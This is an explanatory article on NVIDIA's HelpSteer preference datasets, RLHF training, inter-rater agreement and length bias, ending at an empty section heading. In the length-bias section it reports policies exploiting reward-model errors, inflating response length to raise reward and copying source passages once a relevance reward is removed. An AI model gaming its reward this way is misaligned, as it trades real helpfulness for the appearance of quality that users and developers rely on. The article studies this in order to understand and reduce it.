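# Multi-attribute human preference data for aligning language models, and the role of data quality and quantity

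## What is multi-attribute preference data, and what is it for?

Preference data are judgements of a language model's responses, made by people or by another model. Developers use them to train the model to give the responses people want. In most preference data, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In multi-attribute preference data, the rater scores each response on several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. NVIDIA released an open dataset of this kind, HelpSteer, in November 2023 and has since published several successors.

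### One prompt, two ways of judging

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes a worked example from its instructions to raters. The prompt contains a paragraph about blue light and a request to summarise it in two sentences. One response only copies the paragraph's opening sentence. Another explains, in two sentences, that blue light is linked to a greater risk of eye damage and that computer and television screens give off a lot of it.

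A rater who has to choose will take the second response. This gives one preference pair, in which the summary is chosen and the copied sentence is rejected. Some datasets also record how strong the preference is. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters could mark a response as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Raters for the original HelpSteer scored each response on its own instead of choosing between responses, giving it a whole number from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes.

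| Attribute | What the rater judges | Copied sentence | Two-sentence summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall, given what the user wanted | 0 | 4 |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and nothing the prompt asked for is missing | 1 | 4 |
| Coherence | Whether the response is clear, consistent and free of repetition | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | How much education or expertise the language demands | 1 | 3 |
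| Verbosity | How long and detailed the response is for what the prompt asked | 1 | 2 |

The ratings contain information that the choice does not. The copied sentence has the top rating for coherence, so a developer can tell without rereading it that its fault is leaving the task undone. The same example has a third response, another good summary, whose ratings match those of the first summary except for a 2 on complexity. A rater forced to choose between the two summaries would still produce a preference pair, and unless the form allows for ties or degrees, that pair would look exactly like the one-sided pair above.

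Unlike with the other three attributes, a higher score for complexity or verbosity is neither always better nor always worse. Expert vocabulary that suits a specialist would confuse a child. Verbosity is also rated relative to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can receive different ratings.

Ratings can be turned into preference pairs by treating the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the chosen one, but the five ratings can't be recovered from a choice. Wang and colleagues also argue that rating responses individually is more practical because the work grows in proportion to the number of responses, whereas comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine.

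### From judgements to an aligned model

After its initial training, a language model can predict the next word of internet text, which is a different skill from following instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the three steps OpenAI used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Most later work builds on these steps.

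1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. On these rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, higher for responses that the contractors would prefer.
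3. In the last step the policy, meaning the model that writes the responses and that OpenAI wanted to align, answered a further 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored its responses, and a reinforcement learning method called PPO adjusted the policy so that its scores rose.

The third step uses the reward model in place of human raters, because people could not score every response the policy writes during training. The method also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from the SFT model, partly because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Contractors preferred the responses of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

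Developers have since varied each part of this recipe. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from choices between responses, and the difference between its scores for two responses predicts which one a rater would prefer. A regression reward model learns to predict the ratings. REINFORCE and RLOO are reinforcement learning methods that can replace PPO, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. SteerLM, the method for which NVIDIA built HelpSteer, fine-tunes the policy on responses labelled with their attribute values, without reinforcement learning. A user can then ask for specific values, such as full correctness and moderate verbosity.

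In the versions with a reward model, the policy learns from that model's errors in predicting people's preferences, because the policy is rewarded for exploiting them.

### Why length became the worry

A preference label records which of two responses an annotator chose, but not why. If the preferred response in a dataset is longer somewhat more than half the time, a reward model can score well by favouring length, and a policy trained with that reward model will then write long responses.

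In an early example from OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found that the models' summaries had grown longer. Differences in length explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over a model trained only by imitation. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

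The most damaging evidence came three years later, when Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained small Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). Responses got longer in all three, on WebGPT from an average of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When they compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the rise in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses had little room left to grow.

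They also replaced the reward model with a rule that scored a response only by how close it came to a target length. The policy trained on this rule won 56% of comparisons against the SFT model on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. The policy trained with a real reward model won 58% and 63%.

The language models that judged those comparisons may favour longer responses, but that cannot fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest, the win rate was 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those of the policy trained on the length rule. Training for length, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, apparently changed more than length. Still, on WebGPT, the judges detected almost no benefit from using a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human choices instead of the crude length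 rule.

The preference data favored longer responses only slightly. Always picking the longer response would have matched the recorded choice in 56% of WebGPT pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models learned a much stronger bias towards length. They were close to undecided on most training examples, and when they were confident, rightly or wrongly, they usually scored the longer response higher. Length seems to have been easier to learn from the data than quality. Balancing the data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones did not reliably fix the problem. On WebGPT it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD it hardly weakened the link between reward and length.

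Another option is to rate verbosity as its own attribute. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *HelpSteer2* that training a reward model to predict verbosity separately can teach it to distinguish verbosity from quality. This is reasonable, but a rater impressed by length may rate a long response as more helpful, and a separate verbosity rating doesn't correct that. A longer answer may also be better because it contains more of what the user needed.

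### Where the attributes came from

Researchers rated text on several aspects before HelpSteer, but at first they used the ratings to evaluate finished models. Stiennon and colleagues had people score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Their model beat the imitation-trained one on all four, most clearly on coverage, where longer summaries have an advantage. They trained their reward model only on comparisons, not on these scores. Ouyang and colleagues also collected quality scores from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no labels, such as whether a response made up facts, and used them for evaluation.

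Open Assistant, a volunteer project, released an open training set with such labels in April 2023. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged messages in 35 languages. They ranked competing replies and rated messages on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour and other attributes.

Two months later Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether more specific feedback trains a better model. The model's task was to answer questions from supplied passages. Raters marked the parts of each answer that were irrelevant or repetitive and the parts that were false or unverifiable, and noted what was missing, but gave no scores. The team trained one reward model for each of these three kinds of error and combined their outputs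 in PPO. For comparison, the same group of raters also chose between pairs of answers. Both kinds of feedback took roughly six minutes a question.

The detailed feedback did modestly better. Raters judged its answers better overall in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in the rest. One side experiment is relevant to the length problem. When the researchers removed the reward model for relevance, which had discouraged padding, answers became about three quarters longer because the policy started to copy out the passages.

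It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ratings like HelpSteer's, which cover the whole response without marking where its faults are. Wu and colleagues changed two things at once by having raters mark both the type and the location of each error. Location matters by itself. In a second task, where toxicity was the only fault at issue, scoring each sentence instead of the whole text cut the toxicity measure from 0.130 to 0.081.

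NVIDIA created HelpSteer after finding problems with the Open Assistant dataset. Wang and colleagues had used Open Assistant with SteerLM and found some responses inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or long-winded. Results were weak on tasks that come with a reference text, such as summarising and rewriting, which they suspected volunteers had found unappealing. They also thought creativity and humour were the wrong attributes for a general assistant, because they can help with writing a story but not with classifying a document. Their own list draws on the earlier work and includes correctness and coherence, which are close to what OpenAI's raters had scored in summaries. Paid raters then scored 37,120 responses.

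Of the two large successors to HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs of responses rated on the same five attributes, while HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 pairs with graded preferences and no attribute ratings.

### The tests that researchers use

Three tests evaluate reward models by counting how often the model gives the better of two responses a higher score. RewardBench uses 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench covers similar subjects, but the differences between its responses are subtler, sometimes just a single wrong word in the chat section. It also varies the length and formatting of the responses. JudgeBench tests whether the model can tell a correct response from an incorrect one on questions of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming.

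RM-Bench directly measures how much a reward model favors longer responses. Wang and colleagues ran it on a reward model they had trained on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference. When both responses were concise, the model preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when only the wrong response was wordy. A second reward model, trained on the part of the dataset in other languages, dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. This bias therefore persisted in 2025, even with carefully collected choices, and its size depended heavily on the training data.

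The other tests apply to the finished model. MT Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 or a similar model scores the answers from 1 to 10. Arena Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from real users, and a strong language model again judges the answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and, in the version used for HelpSteer, measures how much probability the model assigns to the true answers among several options.

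### Three open questions

HelpSteer and its successors let researchers test three questions. The first is whether a model learns anything from five ratings that it would not learn from a single rating of helpfulness. The second is which training method makes the best use of the extra ratings. Most methods were designed for choices between responses and have no obvious way to use a verbosity score. The third is how much data is needed. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat model on about 1.4 million comparisons, well over a hundred times the number of response pairs in HelpSteer2, and NVIDIA bet that careful ratings could replace most of that volume.

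## How are the ratings collected, and how far do raters agree?

NVIDIA's approach of using small datasets works only if the ratings are good, and its main evidence that they are is agreement between raters. On the measure it uses, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 when collection of HelpSteer2 began, while agreement on preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference is 0.890. Clearer instructions and better raters probably explain some of the difference, but a large part comes from discarding judgements that disagreed, which raises agreement even if the remaining judgements are no more accurate.

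### HelpSteer: one rater per response

Collection began with 10,459 prompts, each a single request with no earlier conversation. Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data, wrote about half of them, and the rest came from templates. The prompts covered eight kinds of task, including the five on which Open Assistant had given weak results. Many included a reference text, so the average prompt was about 2,500 characters long.

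An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters then generated four responses to each prompt, sampled with some randomness so that the responses would differ.

Scale AI used about 200 raters in the United States. Candidates did trial assignments, including a check of their English, and then took a training course that ended with a test rating 35 responses. Each response went to a single rater. At least two people at Scale AI reviewed every annotation, and NVIDIA then ran its own checks. The final dataset has 37,120 rated responses, nearly 90% of those the model had written.

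The guidelines define every level of every attribute. The lowest, middle and highest levels give the idea.

| Attribute | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useless; misses what the user wanted | Partly useful, but falls short of the user's overall goal | Extremely useful and in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Everything is wrong or invented, or the task is not attempted | Right and wrong information mixed, perhaps with details missing | Nothing false or misleading, and nothing necessary left out |
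| Coherence | Impossible to understand | Somewhat unclear, with contradictions or confusing passages | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Anyone can follow it, including children | Readable with a high-school education | Technical language that an expert could have written |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Average length for what the prompt asks | Particularly long, wordy or detailed for what the prompt asks |

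The copied sentence about blue light was entirely true but scored only 1 for correctness because it left out most of what the user had asked for. A response can score 4 for verbosity whether its length comes from padding or rich detail, so a rater who dislikes the length has to reflect that in the helpfulness score.

In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, NVIDIA uses an example to teach raters to mark down unneeded words, at least when the user has asked for a one-word answer. The prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. A response that gives the same answer in a full sentence gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness.

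### Does rating responses singly save work?

Wang and colleagues expected rating each response separately to require fewer judgments than comparing every pair, because k responses need k ratings but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. For HelpSteer, this meant about 42,000 ratings instead of about 63,000 comparisons.

This contrasts rating with the most laborious way of comparing responses, which is to judge every pair. Raters who rank responses, as OpenAI's contractors did, can skip many pairs, because if they prefer A to B and B to C, they don't need to compare A with C. Each HelpSteer rating also consists of five scores, while a comparison can be a single click.

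Rating responses individually takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair only when there are more than three responses. Three responses require three ratings or three comparisons, while two require two ratings but only one comparison. NVIDIA used two responses per prompt in every later dataset, so the remaining reason to collect ratings was the information they contain.

A more serious weakness of HelpSteer's procedure was that only one person rated each response, so nobody can tell from the data whether a rating of 2 was careful or careless.

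### HelpSteer2: several raters per response

For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA changed almost every step. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA kept only the users' messages and removed prompts that were not in English or contained code, because it did not expect its raters to be able to judge the answers. It sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, giving extra weight to the most complex prompts. About 29% of the prompts continued an earlier conversation, and for these an NVIDIA model rewrote the assistant's earlier replies.

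Each prompt had two responses, always from different sources. Several generations of NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of the responses, the open model Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote 6%. NVIDIA used several sources because it wanted a wider range of quality and style than in the original HelpSteer, where all the responses came from one model.

Raters for HelpSteer2 scored the two responses one after the other. Wang and colleagues chose this approach because two responses are less tiring to judge than four, and because a rater who sees both can make the difference in scores reflect the difference in quality. The scores were therefore no longer independent, since raters compared the responses as they scored them.

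The largest change was in the number of raters. NVIDIA's early trials had suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training, so at least three people now rated each response, out of a pool of about 1,000 in the United States. The procedure for settling disagreements had several parts:

1. If the three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. The average was 3.41 raters, which implies that roughly one response in five needed the extra pair.
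2. NVIDIA kept only the three ratings that agreed most.
3. While collection was under way, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account.
4. Scale AI removed the work of raters whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others.
5. If the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than two points, NVIDIA deleted the whole pair. This removed about 10% of the samples.

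By the end, Scale AI and NVIDIA had thrown out about half of all annotations. What remained was 10,681 pairs of responses.

### The two preference datasets

After scoring both responses, the HelpSteer2 raters also chose between them and wrote down the reason for their choice. NVIDIA published these results later, in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Raters had seven options: they could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. NVIDIA coded preferences for the first response from −3 to −1 and preferences for the second from 1 to 3. It left out a tie to make raters look harder for small differences.

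NVIDIA told raters to weigh instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses.

The choices mostly followed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the gap in helpfulness. But when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, the raters' combined choice favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a direct choice can pick up differences too small for a five-point scale. Raters also preferred the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%). They may have favoured what they had just read, or stronger models may by chance have supplied more of the second responses.

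HelpSteer3-Preference extended the method to harder material. Of its 40,476 pairs, 18,638 are general, 4,918 cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 8,857 cover code, and 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Seventeen models from several companies wrote the responses, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions judged them. STEM raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed work experience in software engineering, and raters for other languages had to be fluent in them.

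HelpSteer3-Preference provides overall preferences instead of attribute ratings, but raters still scored all five attributes, now from 1 to 5, before stating a preference. NVIDIA's guidelines said that a slightly better response should score at most one point higher on helpfulness, and a much better one at least two points higher. The strength of a preference therefore largely reflects the difference in helpfulness scores.

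How strongly raters prefer one response may also depend on which company managed them. Scale AI managed the general, scientific and code parts, where preferences cluster around "better" in both directions. A second company, Translated, managed the multilingual part, where they cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give firmer verdicts, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference.

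| Dataset | Size | Raters | Judgements per item | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 37,120 responses | About 200, all in the US | 1 | Five ratings from 0 to 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs | About 1,000, all in the US | 3 to 5, closest three kept | Five ratings from 0 to 4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 pairs, after removal of near-ties | The HelpSteer2 raters | 3 to 5, closest three kept | Preference from −3 to 3, with reasons |
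| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs, including near-ties | Over 6,400, in 77 countries or regions | 3 to 5, closest three kept | Preference from −3 to 3, with reasons |

### How weighted kappa works

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same rating. It makes raters look more reliable than they are when most responses deserve the same score, because two people who always answer 4 without reading will agree perfectly. It also ignores the size of a disagreement, so ratings of 3 and 4 count the same as ratings of 0 and 4.

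Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems. It squares the gap between two ratings, so that a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one, and it compares the result with chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every rating by one person with every rating by the other, regardless of which response each rating belongs to. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than this pairing would produce.

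Suppose one rater gives five responses the scores 4, 3, 2, 4 and 0, and another gives them 3, 3, 2, 4 and 2. The gaps are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 5, an average of 1. If the two raters' scores were paired at random, the average squared gap across the 25 possible pairs would be 2.84, so kappa is 1 − 1/2.84, or about 0.65.

If the fifth response is deleted, the average observed gap falls to 0.25, the chance figure falls to 1.25, and kappa rises to 0.80, even though neither rater has become more careful or changed a score. The fifth response accounted for four fifths of the total squared disagreement. Any filter that removes the widest disagreements works in the same way, because this measure counts those most heavily.

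Kappa also depends on how much the responses differ in quality, and tends to be lower when they are similar. Nearly all the responses in HelpSteer2 were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, and coherence has a final kappa of only 0.428. If two raters use the scale in the same way, the squared difference expected by chance between their scores is about twice the variance of the ratings. The published standard deviations, 0.65 for coherence and 1.27 for helpfulness, then imply an average squared difference between two raters' scores of about 0.5 for coherence and 0.7 for helpfulness. These figures are rough because the published deviations are for averaged ratings, but they don't suggest that raters disagreed more about coherence. The coherence ratings are still of limited use for telling two responses apart, because so few responses were incoherent.

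### What raised the agreement figures

Wang and colleagues report kappa for HelpSteer2 at three stages.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After deleting disputed pairs | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

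Kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings, and dropped raters who often disagreed with the rest. Clearer guidelines can make people judge more alike, while keeping the closest ratings raises kappa by construction. Dropping raters could have either effect, because someone who often disagrees may be careless or may have unusual standards. The published figures do not separate these effects.

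Choosing which ratings to keep can produce high agreement by itself. If three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, at least two of them will always give the same answer. A researcher who keeps only two matching answers to each question will find perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, even though the answers are random. NVIDIA's rule was much milder, because about four fifths of the responses had only three raters, which left no ratings to choose between. The rule applied only to the other fifth, where raters had disagreed, but most of the squared disagreement would have been there.

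There is some evidence that the other changes mattered too. In the last step, NVIDIA deleted pairs according to their helpfulness ratings. This raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and by nearly as much for correctness, which raters scored almost identically to helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. The earlier changes raised kappa for all five attributes, including by 0.194 for verbosity and 0.218 for coherence, which selection on helpfulness alone would be unlikely to do. However, Wang and colleagues do not say which ratings they compared when they picked the closest three, so this evidence is only suggestive.

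HelpSteer2-Preference shows the effect of filtering more clearly, because Wang and colleagues applied the filters to a fixed set of judgements. The raw choices had a kappa of 0.489. When they kept only the three closest judgements for each pair and removed pairs in which those three still spanned more than two points, kappa rose to 0.843. That rise is larger than the one in agreement on helpfulness from all of HelpSteer2's improvements together.

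In their example, four raters give a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the pair is deleted. If the second rater had answered 1 instead of −1, the closest three would be 1, 2 and 3, and the pair would have entered the dataset with an average of 2, meaning that the second response is better. That average would not show that one rater thought the first response much better.

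The last filter removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, bringing kappa to 0.878. With the wide spreads already removed, the only retained judgements that can point in opposite directions are −1 and 1. Any three of these that conflict average to a third of a point either way, which rounds to zero, so the pair is deleted. The retained raters therefore agree on which response is better in all 7,118 remaining pairs, though they may differ on how much better it is.

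HelpSteer3-Preference reports an overall kappa of 0.890, compared with 0.878 for the earlier dataset. The comparison is slightly unfair to the new dataset because only its figure includes near-ties; with them included, the earlier figure is 0.843. But preferences in the new dataset are also more spread out, which raises kappa even if raters agree no more closely. The calculation used above for coherence puts the average squared gap between two raters at about 0.9 in the earlier dataset and 0.8 in the new one, a modest improvement. It also suggests that the multilingual raters, whose kappa of 0.857 is the lowest of the four parts, were about as close to one another as the other raters were.

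Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. They also discarded a pair if even one rater called both responses invalid. They report agreement only after this filtering, so it is unknown how well the 6,400 specialists agreed before it.

A kappa calculated after filtering therefore measures agreement only among the judgements that NVIDIA kept. The raw figures are a better guide to how often a new rater would agree with the dataset on a new prompt. Filtering may still improve the data, but that depends on whether most disagreements are mistakes. If they are, three raters who agree are more likely to be right than one chosen at random.

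### When disagreement is a matter of taste

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that many of them are not. Three of the researchers had worked on HelpSteer2, and the team re-examined its individual ratings, including those of pairs that NVIDIA had deleted. They also used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs.

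Each HelpSteer2 rater's preference was inferred from the gap between their helpfulness ratings for the two responses, with one point counted as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. A pair was diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this test, 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs were diverging. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one rater significantly preferred one response and another significantly preferred the other. Kappa for the inferred HelpSteer2 preferences was 0.389.

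That figure and the 0.489 for raw choices in HelpSteer2-Preference both come from the full collection, part of which took place after NVIDIA had clarified its guidelines. Raters evidently still disagreed a good deal after the clarifications.

The team then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. In HelpSteer2, verbosity played a part in 44% of the sampled pairs, formatting in 32%, and aesthetic taste in 22%. Errors in a response, which raters may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in 24%. In 22%, raters could reasonably understand the prompt in different ways. For example, one user wrote only "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited.

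Raters tend to favour longer responses on average, but individual preferences differ. In MultiPref, for example, two responses to a question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and people disagreed about which was preferable. An average helpfulness rating hides this disagreement. A separate verbosity rating doesn't reveal it either, because it records how long the response is rather than how long the rater wanted it to be.

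The researchers inferred these causes from the pairs, not from the raters' own explanations. If a tired rater skimmed both responses and picked the longer one, a researcher looking for causes would naturally attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Three of the researchers labelled a further 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they assigned the same causes, and their kappa on HelpSteer2 was 0.58. A better test would have the same raters judge the same pairs again some weeks later, because raters with settled tastes would mostly repeat their answers, while careless raters would often change them. The HelpSteer procedure does not include this step.

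Zhang and colleagues' second argument does not depend on inferring why raters disagreed about particular pairs. If disagreement were random carelessness, the text of a pair could not be used to predict whether it would divide people. They trained reward models to make this prediction, starting from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. One version replaces the usual single score for each response with a bell curve, which has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of responses A and B then also follows a bell curve, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB, where ρ allows for the fact that raters judge similar responses alike. The area under this curve between −0.5 and 0.5 is the predicted share of raters who see a tie. The area from 0.5 to 1.5 is the share who slightly prefer A, and the area beyond 1.5 is the share who significantly prefer it.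 Training adjusts the curves until these shares match the raters' answers. A pair is likely to be divisive if the two responses' means are close and their curves are wide.

Another version predicts what share of raters would give each of the five helpfulness ratings, and classifies a response as divisive if it is likely to receive both the lowest and highest ratings.

Given one pair of responses on which raters sharply disagreed and one on which they agreed, the bell-curve model identified the disputed pair 58% of the time on HelpSteer2, and the model that predicts all five ratings did so 65% of the time. Ordinary reward models, which can indicate uncertainty only by giving two responses similar scores, were right 48 or 49% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The bell-curve model predicted which response raters preferred as well as the ordinary models did.

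Disagreement is therefore not purely random, and the disputed ratings contain some information, although 65% is a modest success. Differences in taste may not be the cause. Some responses are harder to judge, for instance because they contain an error that only some raters will notice, and a model could learn to recognise those responses too.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA let helpfulness ratings differ by at most two points on a scale from 0 to 4, so ratings of 2, 3 and 4 pass the filter, and ratings of 1, 3 and 4 do not. They describe this limit as a balance between keeping data and removing noise, and acknowledge that raters can differ because of subjectivity or individual preference as well as misunderstanding. A stricter limit would have removed more legitimate differences of opinion along with more mistakes.

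The threshold filters pairs by how much raters disagree, regardless of why. If some raters want a brief answer and others a thorough one, the threshold may remove a pair that everyone judged carefully. If three raters all miss the same false statement, the pair stays in the data and counts as perfect agreement. Raters in the first two datasets all lived in the United States, so shared assumptions could have the same effect, and Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that the HelpSteer ratings reflect what people elsewhere find helpful.

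The preference datasets filter out more of the variation that comes from raters' personal taste. NVIDIA told raters to use "slightly better" for minor differences and for matters of personal preference. When raters of the same pair slightly prefer different responses, the average rounds to zero and the pair drops out of training. The rule that the shorter response wins a tie also raises agreement by giving raters a convention to follow where they might otherwise have disagreed.

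The choice of prompts has a similar effect. Safety refusals contributed to 16% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and to none of those in HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA had raters skip any request for unsafe content or for medical, legal or financial advice. Some of the difference in agreement between datasets may reflect how many contentious questions they contain.

Deleting pairs that divide raters is defensible when a reward model gives each response a single score. But disagreement over taste isn't label noise in the usual sense, because there is no correct judgement for the labels to differ from. Keeping the disputed labels isn't enough to make an ordinary reward model reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained such models on every rater's judgement instead of the majority view, and the models still favoured one response about as decisively in pairs that divided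 raters as in pairs on which they agreed. To use the disagreement, a developer needs both the individual ratings, which Zhang and colleagues have released for HelpSteer2, and a reward model that can represent a spread of opinion.

Filtering the training data also leaves the benchmarks unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues gave HelpSteer2 pairs to a language model with the judging instructions from Arena Hard, it picked a winner in 64.6% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 65.0% of those on which they sharply disagreed. They also used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in a second benchmark, WildBench. For 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and in all 21 the benchmark's judge preferred the response that complied.

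## Do separate attributes tell a model more than one overall rating?

Raters can agree closely on all five attributes even if some of the attributes measure the same thing. In both HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, the correctness rating nearly duplicates the helpfulness rating. In HelpSteer, adding coherence, complexity and verbosity to correctness barely improves predictions of helpfulness. Complexity and verbosity do carry separate information about style, which helps a developer control how a model writes but is a poor guide to which of two responses is better.

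### Correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same rating

Wang and colleagues report each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the two datasets. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in helpfulness that a linear prediction from that attribute accounts for.

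| Attribute | HelpSteer: correlation | Squared | HelpSteer2: correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 72.7% | 0.94 | 88.9% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 40.3% | 0.50 | 24.8% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 5.6% | 0.18 | 3.3% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 6.5% | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The squared figures overlap, so they can't be added up. For the original HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues predicted helpfulness from the other four attributes together and accounted for 73.0% of its variance. They present this as a comprehensive picture of what makes a response helpful. But correctness alone accounts for 72.7%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only about 0.3 percentage points. Each attribute's contribution is statistically significant, but with 37,120 ratings, even a contribution of 0.003 percentage points would be.

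Some of this overlap comes from the guidelines. Correctness includes completing the task, so an accurate but useless response can't score well on it, and a separate helpfulness rating adds little information. Open Assistant's attributes overlap far less with its overall quality rating, with correlations of 0.34 for creativity and −0.10 for humour. NVIDIA took these low correlations as support for dropping both attributes. That is reasonable, but attributes chosen because they predict helpfulness will tend to repeat what the helpfulness rating already measures.

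Coherence became a weaker predictor in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the responses were coherent. Verbosity also became a weaker predictor, but the reason is less clear. Wang and colleagues conclude that length and detail influenced the HelpSteer2 raters less. But the responses were also three times as long on average (1,493 characters instead of 497), so fewer of them could have been unhelpful merely because they were too short. A correlation also measures only a steady rise or fall. If raters prefer medium lengths, or if some want brevity and others want detail, the correlation can be close to zero even though length matters to all of them. HelpSteer2 raters often disagreed about verbosity, which suggests that something like this happened.

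### One impression or five judgements?

The same person scored every attribute of a response, so one overall impression could have influenced all five scores (a halo effect).

The published figures for HelpSteer2 allow a rough check. Two raters' helpfulness scores had a final kappa of 0.791. If this is treated as the correlation between two single raters, a standard formula for averages gives the correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of three raters:

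3 × 0.791 / (1 + 2 × 0.791) ≈ 0.92

Yet the correlation between a single panel's helpfulness and correctness scores is 0.94, so its correctness scores predict its helpfulness scores slightly better than a second panel's helpfulness scores would. Filtering probably inflated the kappa, in which case the true gap is wider. Such a gap can exist only if whatever makes a rater unusually generous or harsh on one attribute also affects the other. A halo effect would explain this, but so would oversights, since a rater who misses a false statement will score both attributes too high.

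Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found more direct evidence of a halo. They asked crowdworkers whether model responses contained each of ten kinds of error, and told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The same model had written some of the responses for a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more self-contradictions and factual errors in them, even though a misplaced response is no more likely than any other to contain either. They did not report more repetition, refusals or formatting errors, so the bad impression seems to have spread mainly to faults that take effort to check.

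Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, several examples and trained raters to weaken the effect. HelpSteer used all three, so the effect may be weaker in its ratings. NVIDIA could test this by having different people rate different attributes of the same response.

### What an overall score misses

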